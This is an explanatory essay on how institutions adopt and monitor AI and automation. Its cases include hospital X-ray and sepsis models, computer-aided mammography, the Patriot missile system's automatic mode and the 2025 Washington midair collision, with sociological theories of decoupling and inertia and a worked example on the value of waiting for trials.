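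The trial does not show whether AI helps people read X-rays, because readers could see the AI's findings in both groups. It also tested only one product, though a more accurate one would probably have run into the same delays, because the AI had already flagged the X-rays of most patients with cancer.

### The 53 cancers

The trial also suggests a step where the AI might help more. Woznitza and colleagues sorted the cancers by whether the AI and the person reporting the X-ray had each found anything abnormal on it.

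| AI | Human report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the AI had flagged an X-ray that the report described as normal. These patients waited 68 days longer than those whose cancers both the AI and the report had flagged. Saving half a day for each of the 558 patients would cut total waiting by about 300 days. Diagnosing just five of the 53 at the usual speed would cut it by more.

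Fewer than five may have been avoidable. "Abnormal" covered any finding, so the AI may have flagged an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumor it missed. Cancers that a radiologist overlooks may also be small or faint, and would take longer to confirm even if noticed. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and they knew of only a few cases where the reader had definitely made an error.

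Acting on every flag would overwhelm the hospitals. The AI's findings differed from the report on at least one point for 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. On these X-rays, the AI raised 7,089 flags for lung nodules (small spots that can be early cancers), and experts judged 5,783 of them false. The trusts did only 2,766 CT scans within 14 days of an X-ray during the trial, so a prompt scan for each false nodule flag could have roughly tripled that number.

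Reviewing the disagreements is more practical. Experts reviewed 26,505 of them and recommended some action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) They recommended a referral for suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and 232 cancers turned up in that group, although the original reader had already spotted many of them. Woznitza and colleagues propose studying whether a patient's underlying risk, combined with the AI's findings, could show which dismissed flags deserve another look. A second reader who checked only the dismissed flags of high-risk patients would examine far fewer images than one who checked every dismissed flag.

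### Having a tool without using it

LungIMPACT's software at least got reports out sooner. Some tools and policies change nothing, but an organization may still keep them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt many programs, professions and technologies because society regards them as proper, whether or not they work. Using an accepted technique, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." An organization with the expected departments and procedures finds it easier to get money, staff and public trust.

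Following such rules exactly can get in the way of the work. Organizations deal with this by letting daily work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They maintain this separation by avoiding close inspection and generally assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

Suppose a hospital sets up an AI committee that approves each model based on the vendor's figures and adopts a policy requiring a yearly review. Three years later the paperwork is in order, but nobody has measured any model's error rate. The hospital also has a reason not to measure. If it found that only 12% of an alarm's warnings were real, it would have to fix the alarm, switch it off or be ready to explain in court why it had done neither.

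Decoupling is not always dishonest, and it sometimes protects patients. Nurses who quietly ignore a bad alarm that head office insists on may give better care than nurses who obey it. But head office then keeps believing that the alarm works, and may install it in other wards.

Staff may ignore a tool's alerts because they are tired or overworked, so disuse alone doesn't prove decoupling. Decoupling is the better explanation when the institution gets what it wanted from the tool, such as a line in the annual report or an answer for an inspector, regardless of what happens on the ward.

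### Copying other hospitals

Meyer and Rowan's idea doesn't explain how a technology becomes something a respectable hospital is expected to have. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives three reasons why organizations in the same field become so alike. Governments and other powerful bodies press them to conform. Professionals carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Organizations that are unsure what to do copy others, which DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic isomorphism.

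Few hospitals can measure what an alarm does for patients, so they have good reason to be unsure about AI. Hundreds of hospitals can all be wrong about a tool if most of them adopted it because others had, as an unsure director may do. Adoption by 90 out of 100 hospitals would be strong evidence if each had tested the tool first, but if 3 tested it and 87 copied them, the evidence comes from only three tests.

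Similar behavior doesn't prove copying, though. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that many researchers reversed the original theory by treating similarity as the reason practices spread rather than a possible result. The organizations that kept the first Epic sepsis model long after a better one came out may have copied one another, or each may have accepted what came with its records software. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask hospitals what evidence they looked at before they chose, and the national survey doesn't cover that.

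### Do hospitals check their models?

Hospitals' own tests of their AI are a good place to look for decoupling, because a hospital can easily claim to run them and outsiders rarely see the results. The published figures appear to conflict. A *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues (2025; summarized in McDill 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own data in 2023, and 44% had checked them for bias. A biased model works less well for some groups of patients. ONC's brief reports a rate of 80% for accuracy checks in the same year.

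Both figures come from the same American Hospital Association survey, which asked what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated with local data. The possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and "don't know."

| Kind of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
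| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Monitoring after installation, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The 80% includes hospitals that checked only a few of their models, whereas Nong and colleagues almost certainly counted only those that checked all or most. Their figure for bias matches the first column exactly, and their 61% for accuracy is within two points of it, a difference that could come from how missing answers were handled. They also wrote of hospitals that "systematically evaluated" their models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI* (2025). A year later, two of them used the same cut-off in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which counted a hospital as checking only if it evaluated most or all of its models.

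The stricter figure is more useful to a patient. A hospital that has tested one of its ten models counts toward the 80%, but a patient's score there probably comes from one of the nine untested models.

Even the stricter figure may be too high. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers warned that hospitals may have overstated their checks, given the excitement about AI and the concern about bias. One person answers for each hospital, typically the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. Only about 3% to 5% answered "none," and the rest reported at least some checks. Decoupling would produce this pattern if staff knew of a policy but couldn't confirm that it was followed, but so would honest uncertainty in a large organization.

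Responsibility for the checks is also widely shared. ONC found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors form successive lines of defense. That works if each group has its own job, but groups with the same job may each assume that another has done it. In Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centers, some centers had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided.

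### Unwilling or unable?

Lack of capacity explains some of the missing checks better than decoupling does. In 2024, 76% of hospitals belonging to a larger system checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The gap had grown from 22 points to 35 in a year. Hospitals that build their own models also test them more often, presumably because both jobs need the same specialists. A small rural hospital may have no one who can do either. Nong told Tradeoffs that such hospitals have to choose between using tools they can't validate and going without tools that might help.

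Money and specialists would solve that problem, and Nong points to the federal regional centers that once helped small hospitals install electronic records. Money and specialists would do less for a large system that has analysts and a committee but doesn't want to know what the checks would find. The survey can't distinguish these two cases, but it does show that many hospitals add new AI before checking the AI they already have. Everson and colleagues found that a third of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 did none of the three kinds of check for most of their models, and 28% of that group had already built generative AI, which writes text, into their patient records.

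More encouragingly, the share of hospitals checking all or most of their models for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year. Such a fast rise suggests that hospitals are not content with a policy on paper, though they may only have become better at reporting their checks in the survey.

### Guidance on monitoring, and how to keep it off the shelf

US hospitals now have plenty of advice about what to do after they install a model. AHRQ advises them to define what counts as an AI-related safety event and to give front-line staff a clear way to report one. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required vendors of health software to tell customers how they had validated their predictive tools and what they had done to reduce bias. Nong welcomed the rule's coverage of billing and scheduling models as well as clinical ones.

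The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, that they describe as initial and high-level. According to the law firm Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the guidance warns that a model's performance can drift when the incoming data change, the vendor updates the software or staff change how they work. It recommends that hospitals test a model before they use it, monitor it afterwards in proportion to its risk, and name the people responsible. It also recommends that they try to get the vendor's help testing the model on a sample of patients like their own.

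In June 2026, CHAI released more detailed playbooks for governing AI, and the Joint Commission began offering hospitals and health systems a certificate for responsible use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate is voluntary. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), it recognizes organizations that can demonstrate governance, safeguards, monitoring processes and staff education.

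Meyer and Rowan would probably have predicted that some hospitals will earn this certificate and change nothing else, since a committee and a written process are the easiest things to show a visitor. The certificate could still do good, because a safety officer who has asked for an analyst for years may get one if the hospital wants to pass.

Whether a hospital monitors its models in practice or only on paper depends largely on what assessors ask to see. A hospital can write a yearly monitoring policy in an afternoon. It is much harder to produce last month's error rate for the sepsis alarm, the name of the person who measured it, and an example of a model that the hospital adjusted or switched off because of monitoring. A hospital that has thirty models and has never had to adjust or switch one off has either been very lucky in the models it bought or isn't monitoring them.

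## When delay protects: structural inertia and premature automation

A delay would probably help hospitals that add new AI before checking what they already have. According to one theory in sociology, slowness to change even helps organizations survive.

### Why slow organizations might survive

Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). An organization has high structural inertia if it changes its core more slowly than its surroundings change. Hannan and Freeman counted four things as core: an organization's stated goals, its forms of authority, its main technology and its way of attracting clients. Their argument runs like this:

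1. Organizations survive by being reliable and accountable. A reliable organization performs at about the same standard every time, and an accountable one can show afterwards how it reached a decision. Those that can't do both tend to lose clients, money or legal standing, and fail.
2. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day, with the same roles and the same routines.
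3. Whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change.
4. Organizations with high inertia therefore survive more often, and after a while most of those left are slow to change.

Accountability matters a great deal in medicine, because patients and insurers often can't tell whether a treatment was the best one available. Restating the theory, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a care provider that can show its doctors kept to accepted treatments.

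On this theory, change is also dangerous in itself. While an organization rebuilds its core, it has given up its old routines but not yet mastered the new ones, so it is about as unreliable as a newly founded organization. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004), a later mathematical version of the theory, concludes that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. The effect is stronger when an organization's parts depend on one another in intricate ways and its members can't foresee how a change in one part will affect the rest, as is the case in hospitals.

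Some of the hospital evidence fits the theory too. Software that reorders a queue of X-rays doesn't change a hospital's core, and English radiology staff mostly liked it. Letting AI replace one of two radiologists changes who is responsible for a diagnosis, and Britain and Norway are still testing the replacement.

But the argument depends on organizations dying, and public hospitals, regulators and armies rarely do, even when they perform badly. Selection has therefore had little chance to adjust their inertia, so they may change far more slowly or quickly than is good for the public. Where selection does operate, it favors organizations that keep their funding, and a hospital can stay funded even when its patients are unsafe.

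Herbert Kaufman's *The Limits of Organizational Change* offers a more modest defense of stability that doesn't depend on selection. It points out that people can't work together without a great deal of regular behavior, so the burden of proof normally falls on whoever wants to change it. Existing practice may have defects, but disrupting it could be worse. This is a good reason to ask for evidence before adopting a tool, but it doesn't establish how long a hospital should wait for that evidence, or what it should do if nobody is collecting any.

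### What a year of waiting is worth

In an invented example, a hospital is considering a tool that has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad. A good tool would be worth +100 to patients and a bad one −60, in units such as years of healthy life. A year-long trial would show for certain which it is, but a good tool adopted a year late would be worth only +80.

| Choice | If the tool is good (60%) | If the tool is bad (40%) | Expected value |
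|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | +100 | −60 | 36 |
| Wait a year for a decisive trial | +80 | 0 | 48 |
| Wait a year without a trial, then adopt | +80 | −60 | 24 |

If an AI tool has a 60% chance of being good, and a good tool is worth 100 to a hospital now or 80 a year later, while a bad one is worth −60, then adopting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36. Waiting for a trial is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48, because the hospital rejects the tool if it turns out to be bad. If the hospital waits and nobody runs a trial, it ends up adopting the same unknown tool a year later, which is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 60 = 24. An outsider who sees only that the hospital hasn't bought the tool can't tell whether it is waiting for a trial, which is the best of these choices, or waiting without one, which is the worst.

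Waiting for the trial is worse than adopting now if the delay forfeits more than 40, since 0.6 × (100 − 40) is 36, the same as the value of adopting now. Even if the delay forfeits only 20, the hospital should adopt at once if it puts the chance of a good tool above 75%. Real trials also make mistakes. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting for it would be worth about 34, slightly less than adopting now. The trial has to be right more than five times in six for waiting to be the better choice.

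### Four conditions for a protective delay

Delay protects people best when adoption is hard to reverse. The loss of 60 assumes that the hospital is stuck with a bad tool. If it could notice the problem in use and stop after losing only 10, adopting now would be worth 56, more than waiting for the trial. Waiting is better only if a bad tool would cause a loss of more than 30 before the hospital removed it. A bad tool also becomes harder to remove over time, as staff lose practice in the old method.

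Someone also has to gather evidence during the delay, and that evidence accounts for the whole difference between 48 and 24. In this example, waiting without a trial is worse than adopting now, no matter how short the wait is.

Delay protects only if the existing safeguard works. A year's delay forfeits only 20 because the hospital's existing safeguard already catches most of the danger. If that safeguard has broken down, perhaps because the night shift no longer has anyone to check on patients, the same delay could easily forfeit more than 40.

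Finally, the total harm of waiting has to be small, which a working safeguard doesn't guarantee. A small gap in protection adds up if millions of people depend on the safeguard or the wait is long. If each year of delay adds 20 to the harm, a three-year trial adds 60, which is more than the 24 gained by waiting for it.

### Computer-aided mammography: paying for use before proof

American breast screening adopted an earlier kind of AI without waiting. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they need attention. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and by 2001 radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, began to pay more for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.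 *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) gives these figures and puts the cost at over $400 million a year.

Medicare had a sensible motive for the higher rate. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, it was responding to a shortage of radiologists skilled in mammography, which low fees had caused. But Medicare paid for the use of CAD whether or not it found more cancers, so clinics had a reason to use it and little reason to measure its effects.

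The first large study of CAD in ordinary practice came out five years after the payment rise. Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues (2007) examined screening at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, when seven of the facilities introduced CAD. The study covered 222,135 women, and those screened with CAD were 32% more likely to be called back for tests and 20% more likely to have a biopsy, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that specificity fell from 90% to 87%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20, which could easily be chance.

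A supporter of CAD could have blamed a competency trap, since only seven facilities had used the software and their radiologists were new to it. Lehman and colleagues checked this explanation with 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
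| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so lack of practice doesn't explain them. The last row suggests that CAD may have led radiologists to miss cancers. Earlier research found that radiologists were more likely to miss a visible abnormality if the software hadn't marked it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result in the last row because it comes from a subgroup, and the clinics where radiologists used CAD may have differed in other ways from those where they didn't. The evidence that CAD brought no overall benefit is much stronger. A separate 2011 study, summarized in the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, also found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

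Medicare had good reason in 2002 to wait before paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD). Radiologists were already finding most cancers without it, so the existing safeguard worked. Adoption also proved hard to reverse. Clinics could easily have switched the software off, but Medicare kept paying extra for its use, and in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), Fenton was still asking Congress to end the payments.

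The likely harm of waiting was less clear at the time. Nobody knew in 2002 that CAD found almost no additional cancers. An optimist could have expected it to find one more per 1,000 women, the same gain now considered worthwhile in Britain's EDITH trial.

That uncertainty was a reason to run a trial. Researchers would have needed about 78,000 women in each group to detect a rise from 4.5 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, with 5% significance and 80% power. Although large, such a trial would have included fewer women than Fenton and colleagues' study. Medicare could have limited the higher payment to clinics that took part in the trial.

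English researchers did run a randomized trial of CAD, but as a substitute for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or by both methods. One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers. CAD may therefore have had some value in that role, but American clinics mostly had only one reader to begin with, and they were paying to add CAD at a step where it did little.

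### Patriot: trust in automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot air defense system is a harder case, because some of its automation was necessary. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. It used fixed algorithms rather than modern machine learning, but its operators had much the same job as people who supervise AI today.

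*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s, traces how the system's automatic mode came into regular use. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot had to operate at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, so the Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode.

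The 1991 Gulf War reversed that policy. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army ended the war very confident in the system, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army later reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

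During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile homing in on radar, and then a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units had only 11 engagements in that phase of the war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft.

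The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

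The base-rate problem that affects sepsis alarms is extreme here. If the system misclassified one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones, which is what happened. The calculation is only illustrative, since many flights never came near a battery and crews may have caught other errors. But it shows that a system can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be too dangerous to trust without a check.

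Automation wasn't the only cause. The equipment that identifies aircraft as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and batteries had weak links to other units. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

After the first shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The battery fired at the false track, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

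Delaying all of Patriot's automation would have been a mistake. The batteries engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. People are too slow to intercept ballistic missiles by hand, so without automation the Army had no working safeguard. Against aircraft, crews had a semi-automatic alternative, and a wrong shot could not be undone. The conditions therefore favored automatic fire against ballistic missiles and more human judgment about everything else. That division would still not have saved the F/A-18, because the system had mistaken it for a ballistic missile.

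The Army also had more than a decade between the wars to gather evidence at little risk, but a trial has protective value only if its results reach the people using the tool. Operational tests showed that Patriot misclassified objects, but Hawley's 2007 report found that this information never reached operator training. Crews instead learned to trust "the system without question."

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can, so the order made Patriot largely useless for the rest of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Premature automation had killed three people and then led to restrictions that deprived troops of a working defense.

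### The case that slow adoption is normal

Two well-known failures can't show how often haste does harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more general case for expecting slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, the spread of use through society. They expect diffusion to take decades, though methods can improve in months.

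Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals based on predictions, such as who is likely to commit another crime or mistreat a child. Most of the software relies on statistical techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail in use, and they give the Epic sepsis model as one example.

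Self-driving cars show why testing takes so long. Developers improve a car by driving it, collecting data and trying again in slightly harder conditions. They can't expand each round very much because a mistake could kill someone, so the process has taken over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because its mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

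Institutions also need time to reorganize around a new technology. For nearly 40 years after the first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, hospitals that buy AI for one step of a slow process may gain little until they reorganize the rest of the process.

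Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly where errors have serious consequences, and they want regulators to cover new high-risk uses as they arise. They also see a credible concern that existing rules for high-risk AI have become too onerous. They leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. Even a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. Its main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

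The evidence that adoption is slow is stronger than the evidence that the slowness is useful. A government office may keep an old statistical model because it is safer, or because nobody there knows how to replace it. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of reason in interviews with 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations. These organizations limited AI in critical work to pilots with extensive human oversight, partly by choice. But poor data, a lack of expertise and dependence on vendors also kept pilots from growing into regular use, and delay for those reasons doesn't protect anyone.

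CAD also fits poorly with the idea that safety-critical work has strong built-in limits on how fast it adopts new tools. CAD had FDA approval, and its use rose from under 5% of mammograms to 74% in seven years once Medicare paid more for it. The earlier slow uptake seems to have been due more to money than to caution.

### When models change faster than trials

Even people who value trials may doubt that the results will arrive in time to be useful. MDedge reports that Ferris Hall, a radiologist at Harvard Medical School, warned in a 2007 editorial about CAD that trials might be "quickly passé owing to the emergence of new technology." The problem is bigger now. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its final results in 2026, while developers of leading AI models release new versions every few months. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026)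 reports that the US military can take 12 to 18 months just to certify that a system is secure enough for its network, by which time the version it reviewed is often obsolete.

In the worked example, if the trial result is obsolete, the hospital has to choose a year late and without evidence, so waiting is worth 24 instead of 48. Waiting is therefore better than adopting now only if the result is more likely than not to apply to the version on sale when the trial ends.

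Delay also loses more value when models are better. If a good tool were worth 200 instead of 100, and a year's delay still lost a fifth of that, adopting now and waiting for the trial would each be worth 96. If a good tool were worth more than 200, the hospital should adopt it without the trial.

Rapid progress can also favor waiting. Suppose next year's version of the tool has an 80% chance of being good instead of 60%. A hospital that waits for it has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 60 = 52, even without a trial. But the same reasoning may well apply next year, and if the hospital always waits, its patients will never benefit from any version.

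Hospitals can make trial results less likely to go out of date when a model is updated. Much of a trial tests the arrangement around the model, such as who receives an alert and what that person does next, and those findings are more likely to hold after an update than an accuracy figure. A hospital can also refuse updates during a trial, and it can recheck accuracy fairly quickly by running each new version on the same past records. Kane and Chaudhry propose a similar division for the military, with faster security certification but an independent test of whether each new version works.

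The objection is also weaker for many hospital tools than for general-purpose models. Many hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model for so long that a one-year trial would have finished well before they changed versions.

An institution that can't wait for a trial can still make adoption easier to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend continuous monitoring and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. In the worked example, a hospital that can reliably stop a bad tool before its losses reach 30 should adopt now. To stop the tool reliably, the hospital needs someone measuring its errors, someone with the authority to switch it off, and staff who can still work without it. It also needs to rehearse the shutdown. Patriot's commanders thought they could stop the system from firing by putting the launchers on standby, but one misunderstood order removed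 that safeguard.

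## When delay leaves a known risk unmanaged: the 2025 Washington midair collision

A risk is unmanaged when an institution knows about it, or could see it in its own data, but nobody acts on it. An accepted risk is one the institution has decided to take. Suppose a regulator studies a helicopter route that passes under a runway approach, decides that police and medical crews need it, and publishes its reasons. The regulator may be wrong to accept the risk, but other people can challenge its decision. They can't do that if the route stays open because nobody has looked at it.

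Washington had such a route. On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), details what federal agencies had on file before the collision.

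### How the two aircraft met

A controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which takes about 93% of arrivals when traffic lands toward the north. The approach to runway 33 crosses the river's east bank, where Helicopter Route 4 ran with a ceiling of 200 feet and no side boundaries. A helicopter at 200 feet directly over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

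Such flights mostly relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. But it was dark, the crew were using night vision goggles, and the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but they missed those words because someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone button.

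### What the records showed

| Record | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data on airliners and helicopters near the airport | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| The closest encounters in the same data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically |
| Radar data on helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
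| Airliners' collision-avoidance systems | 2021 to 2024 | 78 orders to climb or descend because of a helicopter |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters |
| Helicopter altitudes on the stretch of Route 4 where the crash happened | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights went above the limit |

(The number 85 appears twice by coincidence.) The first row works out to about 390 encounters a month, most of which were not near-collisions. A nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet, and the radar data don't show whether the pilots had each other in sight. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They happened about twice a month, and all involved an arriving airplane. If one in 1,000 such encounters ended in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 38 years, or about every four years if one in 100 did.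 Nobody knew which rate was closer to the truth, and the FAA had not tried to find out.

### Why nobody acted on the numbers

The FAA monitored collision risk at airports, but Washington's Reagan National didn't stand out. Airliners carry a system that first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders them to climb or descend. Between 2020 and 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. The airport ranked 114th of 257.

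That figure was misleading for two reasons. The FAA's monitoring combined all the traffic at an airport, so the average could hide a danger specific to helicopters. The collision-avoidance system also issues no avoidance instructions to a descending airplane below 900 feet, to prevent nuisance alerts, and the encounters over Route 4 happened far below that height. Milder warnings continue lower down, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record them, so the FAA's measure of risk was weakest where the helicopters passed under the jets.

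Another FAA system, Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), avoided this problem by using aircraft positions. It automatically flagged encounters that looked risky and produced 874 preliminary reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff then reviewed the reports, but Homendy told Congress that these reviews were subjective and mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The reviewers classed none of the 874 as a near midair collision. If a controller has approved visual separation, two aircraft can pass very close to each other without breaking a rule, so a check for violations will tend to clear the encounters that matter most.

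In 2022, the FAA began a more thorough review process meant to show why risky encounters kept happening at a given facility. It withdrew the process after three months to revise it, and in January 2026 it still had no date for nationwide use. An FAA order also required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one for Washington. Radar data on helicopters flying too high were also available, but the FAA had never used them to track the problem.

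Other organizations might have noticed the danger if they had seen the data. PSA Airlines, which operated flight 5342, had no access to the radar counts. Helicopter operators usually didn't learn that they had triggered an alert on an airliner, but one operator that did find out changed its procedures.

### How success came to look like proof

For years, visual separation appeared to work. According to Homendy, the controller on the night of the crash expected the helicopter to stay clear of the airplane because pilots who said they had an airplane in sight almost always avoided it. He was handling up to 12 aircraft, and this expectation made him feel able to attend to his other traffic.

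The airport's managers could take the same comfort from their record, but it was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. If 15,214 encounters pass without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about one in 5,000 encounters (3 divided by 15,214). At 390 encounters a month, that limit would still allow nearly one collision a year. A longer record lowers the limit slowly, and even twenty years without a collision would be compatible with an average of one every seven years.

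The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, engineers repeatedly found damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After each safe return they judged the damage acceptable, and over time they accepted more of it. They followed NASA's procedures throughout, so the gradual change didn't feel like breaking a rule.

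Controllers in the Washington tower similarly came to depend on visual separation, which was legal, to handle more traffic than the airport could comfortably take. They also sent some arrivals to runway 33 to make room. The tower's operations manager described this as "making it work." On the night of the crash, supervisors had one controller handling both the helicopters and the airplanes. In 2023, the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they did this, which made it harder to see how normal the practice had become.

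The term fits the helicopters' altitudes less well, because people can't grow used to a problem they haven't noticed. Half the flights on that stretch of Route 4 exceeded the limit at some point, which is a clear departure from a rule. But altimeter errors meant that crews could be too high without knowing it, and the Army had no system for finding out.

### The warnings from the tower

Some controllers had noticed the danger of the route itself. In May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the tower then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that higher management didn't explain why the FAA hadn't adopted it.

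The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, so that pilots would take extra care where collisions were most likely. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved hotspots for dangers on the ground. That reason had nothing to do with how likely a collision was, and the risk remained unmanaged even though the FAA had answered the request.

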